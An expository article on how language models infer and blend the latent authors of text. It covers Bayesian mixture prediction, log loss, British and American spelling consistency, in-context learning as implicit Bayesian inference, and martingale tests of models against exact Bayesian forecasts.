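# How finite language models misidentify and blend the authors they predict

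## Why predicting text means working out who wrote it

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train these models on writing by millions of people. Most of that writing isn't labeled with who wrote it or why, although both affect which word comes next. To predict well, a model therefore has to infer information about the writer from the text itself. The *latent author* of a text is the unobserved writer, or kind of writer, together with the setting that produced it. *Source* is a broader term for any process that generates a sequence, such as a person, a chess player or a program that emits random symbols.

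Probability theory gives an exact rule for predicting text when the author is unknown. An ideal predictor assigns a probability to every possible author, updates those probabilities with each word, and weights each author's predictions accordingly. Trained models only approximate this. Because their size, their training and the amount of text they can take in are limited, they sometimes settle on the wrong author or use one voice for several writers they cannot tell apart. People call all of this "blending", including cases where the model follows the rule correctly.

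### Log loss and what the author's name is worth

The standard score for a forecast is *log loss*. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/8 costs 3 bits and 1/1000 costs about 10, while certainty in the right word costs nothing. Because probabilities multiply along a text, losses add, and the total loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives to the text as a whole. (Some papers use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, equals 1.44 bits. Others report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits per token.)

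No forecaster can bring the average loss on human writing down to zero, because writers are not that predictable. What a forecaster can reduce is the excess. If the true probabilities of the next word are $p(w)$ and the forecaster uses $q(w)$, the average loss exceeds the best possible by

$$\sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two agree. A forecaster who does not know which of several authors is writing has to use one $q$ for all of them, and pays this excess wherever they would choose differently.

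The excess is easy to find in real books. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model from scratch on the works of each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, using 643,041 tokens per model. They held out one book by each novelist. In all ten repetitions, the model with the lowest loss on each held-out book was the one trained on the same novelist. The margins varied, and L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who both wrote *Oz* books, were relatively hard to tell apart. Because each novelist had a separate model, the experiment doesn't show whether a single model trained on all of them would pick up the same information unprompted.

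An author's name helps prediction most early in a text. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) compared two models of scientific papers, one that was given each author's identity and one that inferred a paper's topics from its words alone. The model with author identities had lower perplexity when only a few words of the paper were available, but the model without them did better once there were more.

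### The hypothetical author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a writer as having beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. From these the writer forms an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the words. The training data contain only the words, from many different writers. The paper argues that a single model trained on them can still infer, partially and approximately, the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's likely writer from the context, and that this inferred state then influences the model's output much as the writer's own state would. In one example, a text asserts that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but a plausible continuation depends on what else someone who did would believe.

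Andreas demonstrated the mechanism with a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe both sets, including the propositions that contradict each other. One author of a randomly chosen type writes each article, which is a list of ten propositions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, without author labels, and then sampled new ones from it. Of the new articles, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted a type B author, and 36% fitted only a type O author. A linear classifier identified the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network from the average state for type A articles, it produced type A text 89% of the time.

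The 98% accuracy is about as good as any reader could achieve. If the two sets are equally large and share nothing, and each token is one proposition, a type O author will by chance draw the first five propositions from a single set in one article out of 16. Those articles look like type A or type B work, and type O authors write a third of all articles, so the highest possible accuracy is $1 - 1/48$, or about 98%. The sampled articles are harder to judge, because an article that mixed A and B by mistake would count as type O. The slight surplus of type O articles could therefore be chance or a little blending.

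For natural text, Andreas relied on other people's experiments. Alec Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and one unit inside it predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Stephanie Lin and colleagues had asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a neutral prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%, though neither prompt contained anything about the questions. Some errors that looked like gaps in the models' knowledge were therefore predictions of how a certain kind of person would answer. Many real gaps remained, since 42%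 of the answers were wrong even under Professor Smith's name.

The author of a text is often separate from the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story completed by a recent *base model*, a model trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. In the story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model needs some account of what each of them believes and wants, and also of the implicit author, who decides what sort of story it is.

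### Averaged forecasts, single-author texts

The mathematics starts from a two-step account of where texts come from: chance selects an author, and the author then produces the words. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses the same account in current statistical theory, with a "latent context" in the author's place. Let $\text{prior}_k$ be the share of texts that author $k$ writes, and let $p_k$ be the probabilities that a predictor would use if it knew that $k$ was writing. The ideal predictor's forecast is then

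$$p(\text{next word}\mid\text{text})=\sum_k p(k\mid\text{text})\;p_k(\text{next word}\mid\text{text}).$$

The weights $p(k\mid\text{text})$ are the *posterior*, the probabilities of the possible authors given the text so far, and the weighted average is the *mixture prediction*. For a text as a whole,

$$p(\text{whole text})=\sum_k \text{prior}_k\;p_k(\text{whole text}).$$

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) write both formulas as integrals over "concepts" and prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior settles on the right concept.

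Both formulas describe the same predictor. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is $\text{prior}_k\,p_k(\text{text})$ divided by $p(\text{text})$. Substituting this into the first formula turns the forecast into the probability of the text with the next word attached, divided by the probability of the text without it. Multiplying these ratios along a text cancels everything except the second formula.

But the second formula also describes picking one author at random and letting that author write the whole text. Sampling word by word from the averaged forecasts therefore produces exactly the same distribution of texts as picking an author at the outset. Each sampled text reads as the work of one author, as long as the authors themselves are coherent, even though the forecasts are averages. The first few words are sampled from the average, but they are evidence of who is writing, so later forecasts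 give more weight to the authors likely to have written them. This narrowing of a generated text to one author is called *commitment*.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of 20 questions to illustrate that the model has made no earlier choice. A person playing the answerer thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot picks no object and only has to keep its answers consistent with each other. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes give a different object that fits all the answers equally well. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a web application for students. A system that writes hidden notes can commit to an object by recording it there at the start, but the notes are part of the text, so this only makes the choice happen earlier in it.

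Not being given the author's identity adds surprisingly little to the ideal predictor's loss. The probability it assigns to the whole text is a sum over candidate authors, and this sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Its total loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor given the author's identity by at most $\log_2(1/\text{prior}_k)$ bits, where $k$ is the true author. With 50 equally common authors, this bound is 5.6 bits, regardless of the text's length. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* proves more generally that the mixture forecast converges to the true source's forecast, provided the true source is among the candidates.

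Real models depart from this ideal in ways that researchers can test. The ideal predictor's posterior over authors may change with the next word, but its average over the possible next words equals the current posterior. Its own samples can therefore make it more certain who is writing without favouring any author on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, checked a consequence of this, called the martingale property, for data whose order carries no information. The language models they tested violated it.

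### Colour and color

If a text is equally likely to come from a British author who always writes "colour, favour" or an American author who always writes "color, favor", the ideal predictor gives each spelling of the first word probability 1/2 and loses 1 bit. If the first word is "colour", the posterior probability of the British author becomes 1, so the predictor gives "favour" probability 1 and loses 0 bits. Half the texts sampled from this predictor use British spelling throughout, and the other half use American spelling throughout.

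A model that ignores the first word when predicting the second gives each spelling of the second word probability 1/2, which is correct for second words in general. It loses 2 bits per text, while the ideal predictor loses 1. It produces the four combinations of spellings equally often, so half its texts are "colour, favor" or "color, favour", mixtures that no author writes.

Counting words would never reveal the fault, since both predictors write "favour" half the time. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (2026) gives a version with coins, comparing tossing several fair coins with tossing them and keeping only the outcomes with exactly half heads. Each coin is fair in both cases, so no rule that looks at one coin at a time can tell the two apart.

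Some language models do write this way. Diffusion language models fill in several words at once to save time, and so choose each without regard to the others. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, prompted one for an answer that had to be either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". When it chose both words in parallel, the likeliest result was "Harry Wars". They point out that such mixtures get some probability even if the forecast for each position is exact. (Exact forecasts could not make a mixture the single likeliest answer, though, since "Harry" and "Potter" would then be equally probable. This model's forecasts must have been somewhat off as well.)

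Ordinary models, which write one word at a time, can also fail to keep their spelling consistent. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, looked at pairs of words that each have distinct British and American forms. In two large web collections, only 9% and 11% of such pairs mixed the conventions. They then tested GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, on sentences that list "preferred words". Directly after a British spelling, GPT-2 gave the British form of the next word a probability of 0.64, counting only the two forms. The matching frequency in an open copy of its training text was 0.66. With ten neutral words in between, GPT-2's probability fell to 0.51, so the British spelling had almost no effect on the forecast even though it was still in the model's input. The frequency for non-adjacent pairs in the training text was 0.72. If that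 is the right forecast, GPT-2 loses about 0.13 bits on each such word, but the training figures are only a rough standard because the test sentences were artificial lists.

### How many words it takes

The spelling of one word can reveal an author, but most evidence is weaker. After any text, the odds of author A over author B are the prior odds multiplied by $p_A(\text{text})/p_B(\text{text})$. Each token therefore adds $\log_2 p_A - \log_2 p_B$ to the log odds, which is the difference between the two authors' losses on that token. If A is writing, the average contribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two authors' distributions. At an average of 0.1 bits per token, 100 tokens add 10 bits, enough to take even odds to $2^{10}$, or about 1000 to 1.

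That is fast for a difference of 0.1 bits per token, which is about 2% of the loss at which Stropkay and colleagues stopped training (3.0 nats, or 4.3 bits, per token). But individual texts vary a good deal. When the evidence consists of many small contributions, its total is roughly normally distributed, and a total with a mean of 10 bits then has a standard deviation of about 5.4 bits. After 100 tokens, the odds can easily be anywhere between 25 to 1 and 40,000 to 1.

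Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, turned these per-token differences into a working method. They trained copies of one model further, each on a different candidate's writing, and assigned a disputed text to the copy with the lowest perplexity. In an earlier version of that work, *ALMs* by Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2024), the method reached 70% accuracy among 50 candidates from 40 tokens of a blog, but needed 400 tokens of a news story. Raising one candidate in 50 to a probability of 70% takes about 7 bits, so as a very rough conversion, each token provided 0.17 bits of evidence about the author in the blogs and 0.017 in the news stories. The true rates are probably higher, because the copies probably missed some of the evidence.

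The number of candidates matters too, since each doubling means the text must supply one more bit of information to identify the author. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, cites an older method that was nearly perfect with two candidates and right 46% of the time with 10,000 bloggers. Longer texts help in large pools as well, though slowly. On *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual test, one model with 8 billion parameters had a correct match among its first five results 15% of the time for short texts and 54% for the longest. A language model in use faces a far larger pool than any of these, but it usually needs to identify only the kind of writer, which takes fewer bits than identifying the individual.

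### Four things that people call blending

In *uncertainty averaging*, the ideal predictor averages over the possible authors while the text doesn't settle who wrote it, as with the even forecast before "colour". This involves no error. Where a researcher can compute the exact Bayesian forecast, the model's forecast matches it. The average narrows toward one author as fast as the evidence allows, and disappears at once if the prompt names the author.

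In *misidentification*, the model assigns most of the posterior to an author who did not write the text. Its forecast is then sharp and resembles that of a real but wrong author. An ideal predictor also does this when a text happens to look like someone else's work, but only as often as its own probabilities imply. Of the texts where it gives the leading author 90%, one in ten should turn out to be by somebody else. A higher rate is a fault in the model. *T5 meets Tybalt* (2023) trained models of three sizes to identify who wrote short passages from early modern English plays, and found that the smaller ones assigned large numbers of passages to the same two or three wrong playwrights. A majority vote over the passages gave the right author for 28.5% of plays with the smallest model and 91.9% with the largest. Top guesses alone cannot establish misidentification, because a reader who is rightly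 unsure will also keep guessing the most common author. The probabilities behind the guesses would show whether the model was unsure or confidently wrong.

*Capacity blending* occurs when a model uses one shared forecast for several authors because it cannot represent them separately or cannot tell them apart. The sign is a forecast that stays flat even after the text has made the author clear, which gives the model a higher loss than the ideal predictor. GPT-2's 0.51 after ten intervening words fits this pattern. Naming the author helps show which cause is responsible. If the name produces a distinct and correct forecast, the model could represent that author but had failed to recognize them. If the name changes little, the model probably had no separate forecast for that author.

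*Narrowing* comes from outside the predictor, through sampling settings or through *post-training*, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. If three quarters of authors use American spelling and the rest use British, a sampling temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales, cuts the share of British texts from 25% to 10%. Each of those texts is still consistently British. Always choosing the most likely word removes them. *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* (2026) notes that temperature and several other common settings shift output away from the training distribution in this way. Because each text remains consistent, detecting narrowing requires drawing many texts and comparing the proportions with the base model's unaltered probabilities.

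Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared models' loss on matched sentences that differed only in a British or American form. In all five model families they examined, the extra loss on the British form was larger after post-training than before, although they caution that only a controlled intervention could show that post-training caused the increase.

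Their results also show how hard it can be to attribute a case to one cause. When they asked for British English, the share of GPT-4o's answers to encyclopedic questions that their classifier labelled American fell from 79% to 45%. For StableLM-2, which has 1.6 billion parameters, it fell only from 74% to 70%. Honest uncertainty about which variety to use cannot explain the answers still labelled American, because the request specified British English. The small change in StableLM-2's answers looks like capacity blending. For GPT-4o, the remaining American labels could reflect narrowing from post-training, and some are surely classifier errors, since the classifier was right on 93% of news passages and had only about 50 words per answer. Comparing base models' raw probabilities before and after the same request would separate these explanations.

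## Synthetic documents and the Bayesian account of in-context learning

These errors are easier to tell apart in artificial text, because the researchers who generate it know which source produced each document. Xie and colleagues used such text to explain *in-context learning*, a model's ability to adapt to its prompt while its weights stay the same. In their example, GPT-3 continues the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it on that task. They argue that the model infers what kind of text the prompt is and continues it accordingly, as it learned to do with ordinary documents.

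### How a prompt identifies its source

The artificial documents come from *hidden Markov models*, which are random processes that move among a fixed set of states. A table of transition probabilities determines how likely each next state is, given only the current one. Each state emits a token, and a reader sees the tokens but not the states. For each training document, Xie and colleagues draw a *concept* at random, which sets the transition table for the whole document. The concept therefore corresponds to the latent author. In real text, one concept might be the usual order of a short biography: name, nationality, occupation.

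A prompt consists of $n$ examples, all generated with the same concept, and a delimiter such as a line break separates them. Each example has $k$ tokens, the last of which is the answer. The final example lacks its answer, and the model has to supply it. If $\theta^*$ is the concept behind the prompt, the posterior weight of any other concept $\theta$ relative to it is

$$\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)},\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}.$$

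If $r_n$ settles at a negative value for every wrong concept, their weights shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, and only the right concept is left.

The difficulty is that no training document looks like this. A biography goes from a nationality to an occupation, while the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The jump is improbable under the right concept too, and it may happen to be less improbable under a wrong one. Each join can therefore add false evidence, and it does so again with every example. Xie and colleagues bound the damage with two error terms, one for the way examples start and one for the delimiters. The right concept is *distinguishable* if, for every other concept $\theta$,

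$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average evidence for $\theta^*$ over $\theta$ in the $j$th token of an example. If each token carries half a bit and the joins can cost up to 4 bits, examples need more than eight tokens. Adding more six-token examples would not restore the guarantee, because each comes with its own join.

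When the condition holds, the ideal predictor's top answer becomes the best possible one as $n$ goes to infinity. The theorem covers only the top answer, not the predictor's probabilities, and assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in training.

The condition fails for concepts that are very close to the right one, but these also predict similar tokens, so confusing them does little harm. Xie and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the excess error then falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$. In the theorem, the number of examples is already infinite and the error falls as they get longer, although *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as improvement with more examples. The result applies only to a test example of the same kind as the others. Two people who write identical small talk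 may disagree about politics, so a prompt full of small talk gives no guarantee about what happens when politics comes up.

### Small networks on artificial documents

These results concern an ideal predictor. To see whether trained networks behave similarly, Xie and colleagues generated a data set called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens from five equally common concepts. They trained transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) and LSTMs (an older type that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory), and tested both on prompts of 0 to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

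The mixture of concepts was essential. When all the training documents came from one concept, extra examples in the prompt made no difference. Training on random transitions didn't produce in-context learning either, even though the network saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.

Xie and colleagues also report that larger transformers did better on prompts even at the same pretraining loss. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, networks of 12 and 16 layers both had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents, but their accuracy on prompts was 81.2% and 84.7%. That difference is well within the error margins, and with a vocabulary of 150 the larger network did no better (98.4% for 12 layers and 98.1% for 16). The LSTM is better evidence that models with similar loss can differ in accuracy on prompts. With the 50-token vocabulary, its loss was slightly worse, at 1.35, but it reached 95.8% with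 about a third as many parameters as the 12-layer transformer.

Average loss is a poor measure of how well a network identifies concepts. By the bound in the previous section, not knowing which of five concepts generated a document adds at most 2.3 bits to an ideal predictor's total loss on it, and these documents average 10,000 tokens. A network could therefore be slow to identify concepts, or easily confused by joins, with hardly any effect on its average loss.

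When Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each, accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. Part of this variation could be correct behavior, since the ideal predictor for these documents does not treat the examples as independent and may give some weight to their order. But the network in this test was their weakest transformer, with four layers and an accuracy of about 60%. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues later found that the smaller networks in this setup had not finished training.

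With 12 concepts whose transitions were close to deterministic, the model was more accurate with no examples than with a few. The first examples lowered accuracy, and further ones could raise it again. Xie and colleagues suggest that the format of the prompt distracted the model at first. That fits their theory, since an unnatural join between examples is especially improbable under a nearly deterministic source.

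### What this predicts about authors

If the account carries over from concepts to authors, identifying a rare author takes more evidence than identifying a common one. When one author is a thousand times rarer than another, it takes about 10 bits of evidence for the rarer author to make the two equally likely. At the very rough rates derived earlier from attribution experiments, that is about 60 tokens of a blog or 600 of a news story.

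An ambiguous prompt should produce an average of the candidate authors' forecasts, but a small difference in evidence is enough for one author to dominate. Bits of evidence add up, so a prompt with 40 bits of evidence for one author and 50 for another favors the second by about 1000 to 1, not five to four. If a model still gives an even mixture after a long prompt, the cause is probably capacity blending or a third author in the training data who writes that way.

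A model should identify an author who was absent from training as the nearest known one. Xie and colleagues' theorem excludes this case, but a standard result in statistics covers it. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on whichever candidate has the lowest average loss on the text. The model therefore misidentifies the author, with more confidence as the text gets longer. When Xie and colleagues tested a transformer on prompts from five new concepts, in-context learning failed. They measured only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the wrong answers were those of the nearest known concept.

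This last prediction depends on what the model treats as a candidate. Mao and colleagues distinguish recognizing a source seen in training from learning a new one in context. In experiments they review, networks trained on a small set of linear functions behaved like Bayesian inference over those functions. Networks trained on a larger set behaved like ordinary least squares, which can fit functions that never appeared in training. Least squares is also Bayesian if the prior covers all linear functions. Human authors share spelling habits, opinions and vocabulary, so a model might represent a new author as a new combination of familiar traits. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that a model might learn meaning and syntax separately and recombine them.

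### Fitting a Bayesian curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the account into a curve that they could fit to data. Suppose that the right source gives each example probability $P^+$ and has prior $\rho^+$, while the alternatives give it $P^-$ and have prior $\rho^-$. After $n$ examples, the predicted probability of the next one is

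$$\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}}.$$

With $K=1$, this is Bayes' rule for a run of identical examples. The coefficient $K$ is the learning efficiency, and $K=0.5$ means that two examples move the posterior as far as one example would under Bayes' rule.

A low prior delays the rise in the posterior, whereas a low efficiency $K$ both delays the rise and makes it more gradual. If the correct source is initially a thousand times less probable than the alternative and each example favours it by 1 bit, then with $K=1$ the odds are even after 10 examples, and the posterior climbs from 10% to 90% within about six. Halving $K$ moves the midpoint to 20 examples and lengthens the climb to about 13. In practice $K$ is harder to interpret, because Arora and colleagues scored only the last token of each example, and the earlier tokens also carry evidence.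 An ideal predictor could therefore have a $K$ above 1, so the fitted value alone doesn't show how much evidence a model fails to use.

They trained new transformers of 1 to 16 layers on GINC-style documents, this time with equal computation for each size. Networks with fewer than three layers did not learn from examples. For the others, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, which is correct for five equally common sources, and $K$ tended to increase with the length of the examples, as it should. When they fitted the whole curve, the Bayesian formula was about as accurate as three formulas with no Bayesian motivation, but it extrapolated better. When fitted to the first 5% of the points, it predicted the rest with a relative error of 4.9%, against 6.2% for the best of the others, a power law.

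Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant on seven released models and a pool of benchmarks. Arora and colleagues therefore say the results are compatible with the Bayesian reading, but do not claim to have proved it.

They also trained their networks further on documents from just one of the five sources. After enough of this training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that source, and larger networks needed more training before this happened. After a shift in the prior, a network can still recover the other sources if the prompt contains enough examples of them. Lower values of $P^+$ for those sources would mean that the network had become worse at predicting them, and in this model no prompt would repair that.

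### The coin test

A good fit to an average curve is weak evidence, because many learning rules produce similar curves. The martingale property is stricter. Suppose that a predictor considers every bias of a coin equally likely and then sees two heads and a tail. The Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is 3/5. Now let the predictor invent the next flip from its own forecast and update on it. With probability 3/5 it invents heads, and its forecast rises to 4/6. With probability 2/5 it invents tails, and the forecast falls to 3/6. The average is

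$$\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}+\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6}=\tfrac{3}{5},$$

so the invented flip has, on average, changed nothing. It shouldn't, because it contains no new information about the coin.

Falck and colleagues give a medical example of what goes wrong otherwise. A company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it adds imaginary patients, the estimated benefit of the drug changes without any new data from real patients. Similar drift in a model that writes prose could make the text read more like a particular kind of author as it grows, even if nothing in the prompt favoured that author.

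Falck and colleagues' 2024 tests covered models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. Given 50 real coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The tests also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a coin shrank as more flips were added. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank too slowly.

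They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The long runs are their weakest evidence because, as they point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each flip has a 22% chance of making one within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. The failures on short runs of bell-curve data are harder to explain this way.

### Tests on newer models

Tests since then have mostly used open models from 2024 and 2025, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested started with a bias toward heads. Telling a base model how often the coin landed on heads made little difference, and it still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Showing these models example flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips helped considerably,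 although even 100 did not remove the error completely.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to bad priors and describe the updating as broadly Bayesian, with a discount on older flips. They showed models 50 flips of a coin that favoured heads, then 50 of one that favoured tails, and fitted a factor $\gamma$ by which each new flip shrinks the weight of all earlier ones. It was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the version trained to follow instructions. These discounts are large. They limit the total weight of the evidence to $1/(1-\gamma)$ flips, about eight for the first version and two for the second, so a model that updates this way never becomes sure of the coin's bias. But forgetting is sensible when the source may change, as it did halfway through this test. A Bayesian who had learned from real documents, with their quotations and changes of speaker,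 would also discount old evidence to some extent.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question repeatedly in one running list. For Llama on a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled, whereas in Falck and colleagues' coin results, departures from the martingale property appeared late. Kim and colleagues note that steady averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

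The answer the model settled on was often worse than its first answer. On commonsense questions, the long lists favoured the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model was asked directly. When Kim and colleagues started the list with five answers obtained by asking directly, accuracy returned to 78%. The list format apparently had much the same effect as the joins in Xie and colleagues' prompts, making the text look to the model like a different kind of document until a few typical answers corrected this.

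*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to identifying an author. It gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters descriptions of four types of film viewer, then 50 ratings by one person, with the film titles removed. The models gave probabilities for the person's type and for the person's rating of another film. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, the distance from the exact Bayesian answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 61 to 45 for the type but rose from 28 to 53 for the rating. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. Some gap was inevitable because the descriptions gave only average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions, but that doesn't explain why the rating predictions got worse as the identification got better.

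Unlike these models, an ideal predictor always uses what it has inferred about the type, because its forecast averages the predictions for each type, weighted by that type's probability. Adding the model's own best guess about the type to the question improved some forecasts, modestly and unevenly. So part of the problem was that the models did not use what they had inferred.

Another part may come from how the question was worded. In a coin test by the same group, small models stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0 or 1. But the prompt asked the models to "predict the next flip", and all seven had been through post-training. If a coin lands on heads 75% of the time, answering "heads" every time gives the most correct predictions. The larger models' extreme probabilities could therefore reflect this strategy rather than an exaggerated belief about the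 coin. The same applies to picking one star rating out of several. Gupta and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by having the model continue a sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on".

### Approximately Bayesian

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact tests and measure how far they fall short using the *gap to Bayes*, the extra loss in bits over the exact Bayesian predictor. For data whose order carries no information, they split the average gap into the part that remains after averaging the model's forecasts over different orders of the same data and the extra loss from using a single order. If the right probability of heads is 0.7 and a model gives 0.6 for one order and 0.8 for another, the averaged forecast is exactly right, while the single forecasts lose about 0.03 and 0.04 bits respectively.

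After 256 random symbols, the gap for Qwen2.5 models was 0.01 to 0.02 bits per prediction with two possible symbols and 0.02 to 0.04 with four. Chlon and colleagues gave even odds a 1% weight in each forecast so that no single symbol could produce an enormous loss. The models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the observed frequencies when data were scarce, which is when those two differ most.

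This is a fair reply to the claim that any violation rules out a Bayesian description, but it is less reassuring about how models infer authors. After 256 symbols, a predictor needs little more than a count, and the prior hardly matters. After only four symbols, each one of four possible kinds, the smaller model's forecasts were still about 0.12 bits from the Bayesian ones, even with the effect of order averaged out. How much order matters also varies by task. When Chlon and colleagues shuffled the pieces of evidence in factual questions, averaging over orders saved Qwen2.5 7B 0.15 bits per token but saved Llama 3.1 8B only 0.014.

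The results may also not transfer between tasks. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), on models as stand-ins for people in social science, argues that transformers can learn to be Bayesian predictors, depending on the training environment. A gap of 0.02 bits is small only compared with the total loss. The news stories discussed earlier yielded roughly 0.017 bits per token about who wrote them, so a model could stay within 0.02 bits of the ideal on average while ignoring the individual journalist entirely.

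## Small transformers compared with the exact Bayesian answer

Nobody can specify the mix of sources a released language model learned from, so its errors on coin flips are hard to trace to a cause. If researchers train a small transformer from scratch on artificial sources, they can compute the exact Bayesian forecast at every position and attribute any loss beyond that forecast's to the network.

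### What merging costs

A network that cannot keep several authors apart has to use one forecast for all of them. The best shared forecast is the average of the authors' own forecasts, weighted by how much each of them writes:

$$\bar p(w)=\sum_k \text{prior}_k\,p_k(w).$$

Its average loss exceeds that of separate forecasts by

$$\sum_k \text{prior}_k\sum_w p_k(w)\log_2\frac{p_k(w)}{\bar p(w)}.$$

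This is the mutual information between the author and the next word, which is the average number of bits the next word provides about who is writing. Merging worsens predictions most where the next word would provide the most information about the author.

Suppose one author uses a certain word with probability 0.9 and another uses it with probability 0.1. If the authors are equally common, merging them gives a forecast of 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.53 bits per choice. If the first author writes 1% of the text, the merged forecast is 0.108 and the loss rises by an average of 0.025 bits. Nearly all of that increase comes from the rare author's text, where the loss rises by 2.4 bits per choice, compared with 0.0005 bits on the common author's text.

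Training minimizes the average loss, so a network short of capacity gains about 20 times less by keeping the rare author separate than it would if the two authors were equally common. Other things being equal, it should therefore overwrite rare authors first. But the loss added by merging an author also depends on how distinctive that author is. Merging two equally common authors who use the word 59% and 41% of the time raises the average loss about as much as merging the rare author, who makes up 1% of the data, with the common one. The network may therefore keep a very unusual rare author separate while merging common authors who differ only slightly.

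### A yardstick for trained networks

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how close small transformers come to the exact Bayesian answer. Each training sequence came from a source with newly drawn parameters, whereas the GINC documents came from five fixed concepts. The networks therefore had no individual sources to memorize and could learn only which family the sources belonged to and how likely each member of that family was.

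Feder and Urbanke compared the network with "informed Bayes", a predictor that is given the family and the prior but, like the network, has to infer each sequence's parameters from its symbols. No predictor can have a lower average loss on sequences drawn from that prior. They scored the network and informed Bayes by their excess loss over a predictor that is given the exact parameters. The network's gap to Bayes is the difference between the two scores.

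In the simplest test, one two-layer network trained on coins that landed on heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another trained on coins of every possible bias. On new 20% and 80% coins, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, almost exactly matching the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors. The first network had therefore learned which biases to expect, in addition to how to count heads.

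### A hidden codebook

A harder family used 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of items, one from a set of two and one from a set of eight. The two items changed independently, each according to its own table of transition probabilities. A codebook assigned a pair to each symbol, and every sequence had a new codebook and new tables. Someone who works out the codebook has to estimate only 58 probabilities from the sequence, instead of 240.

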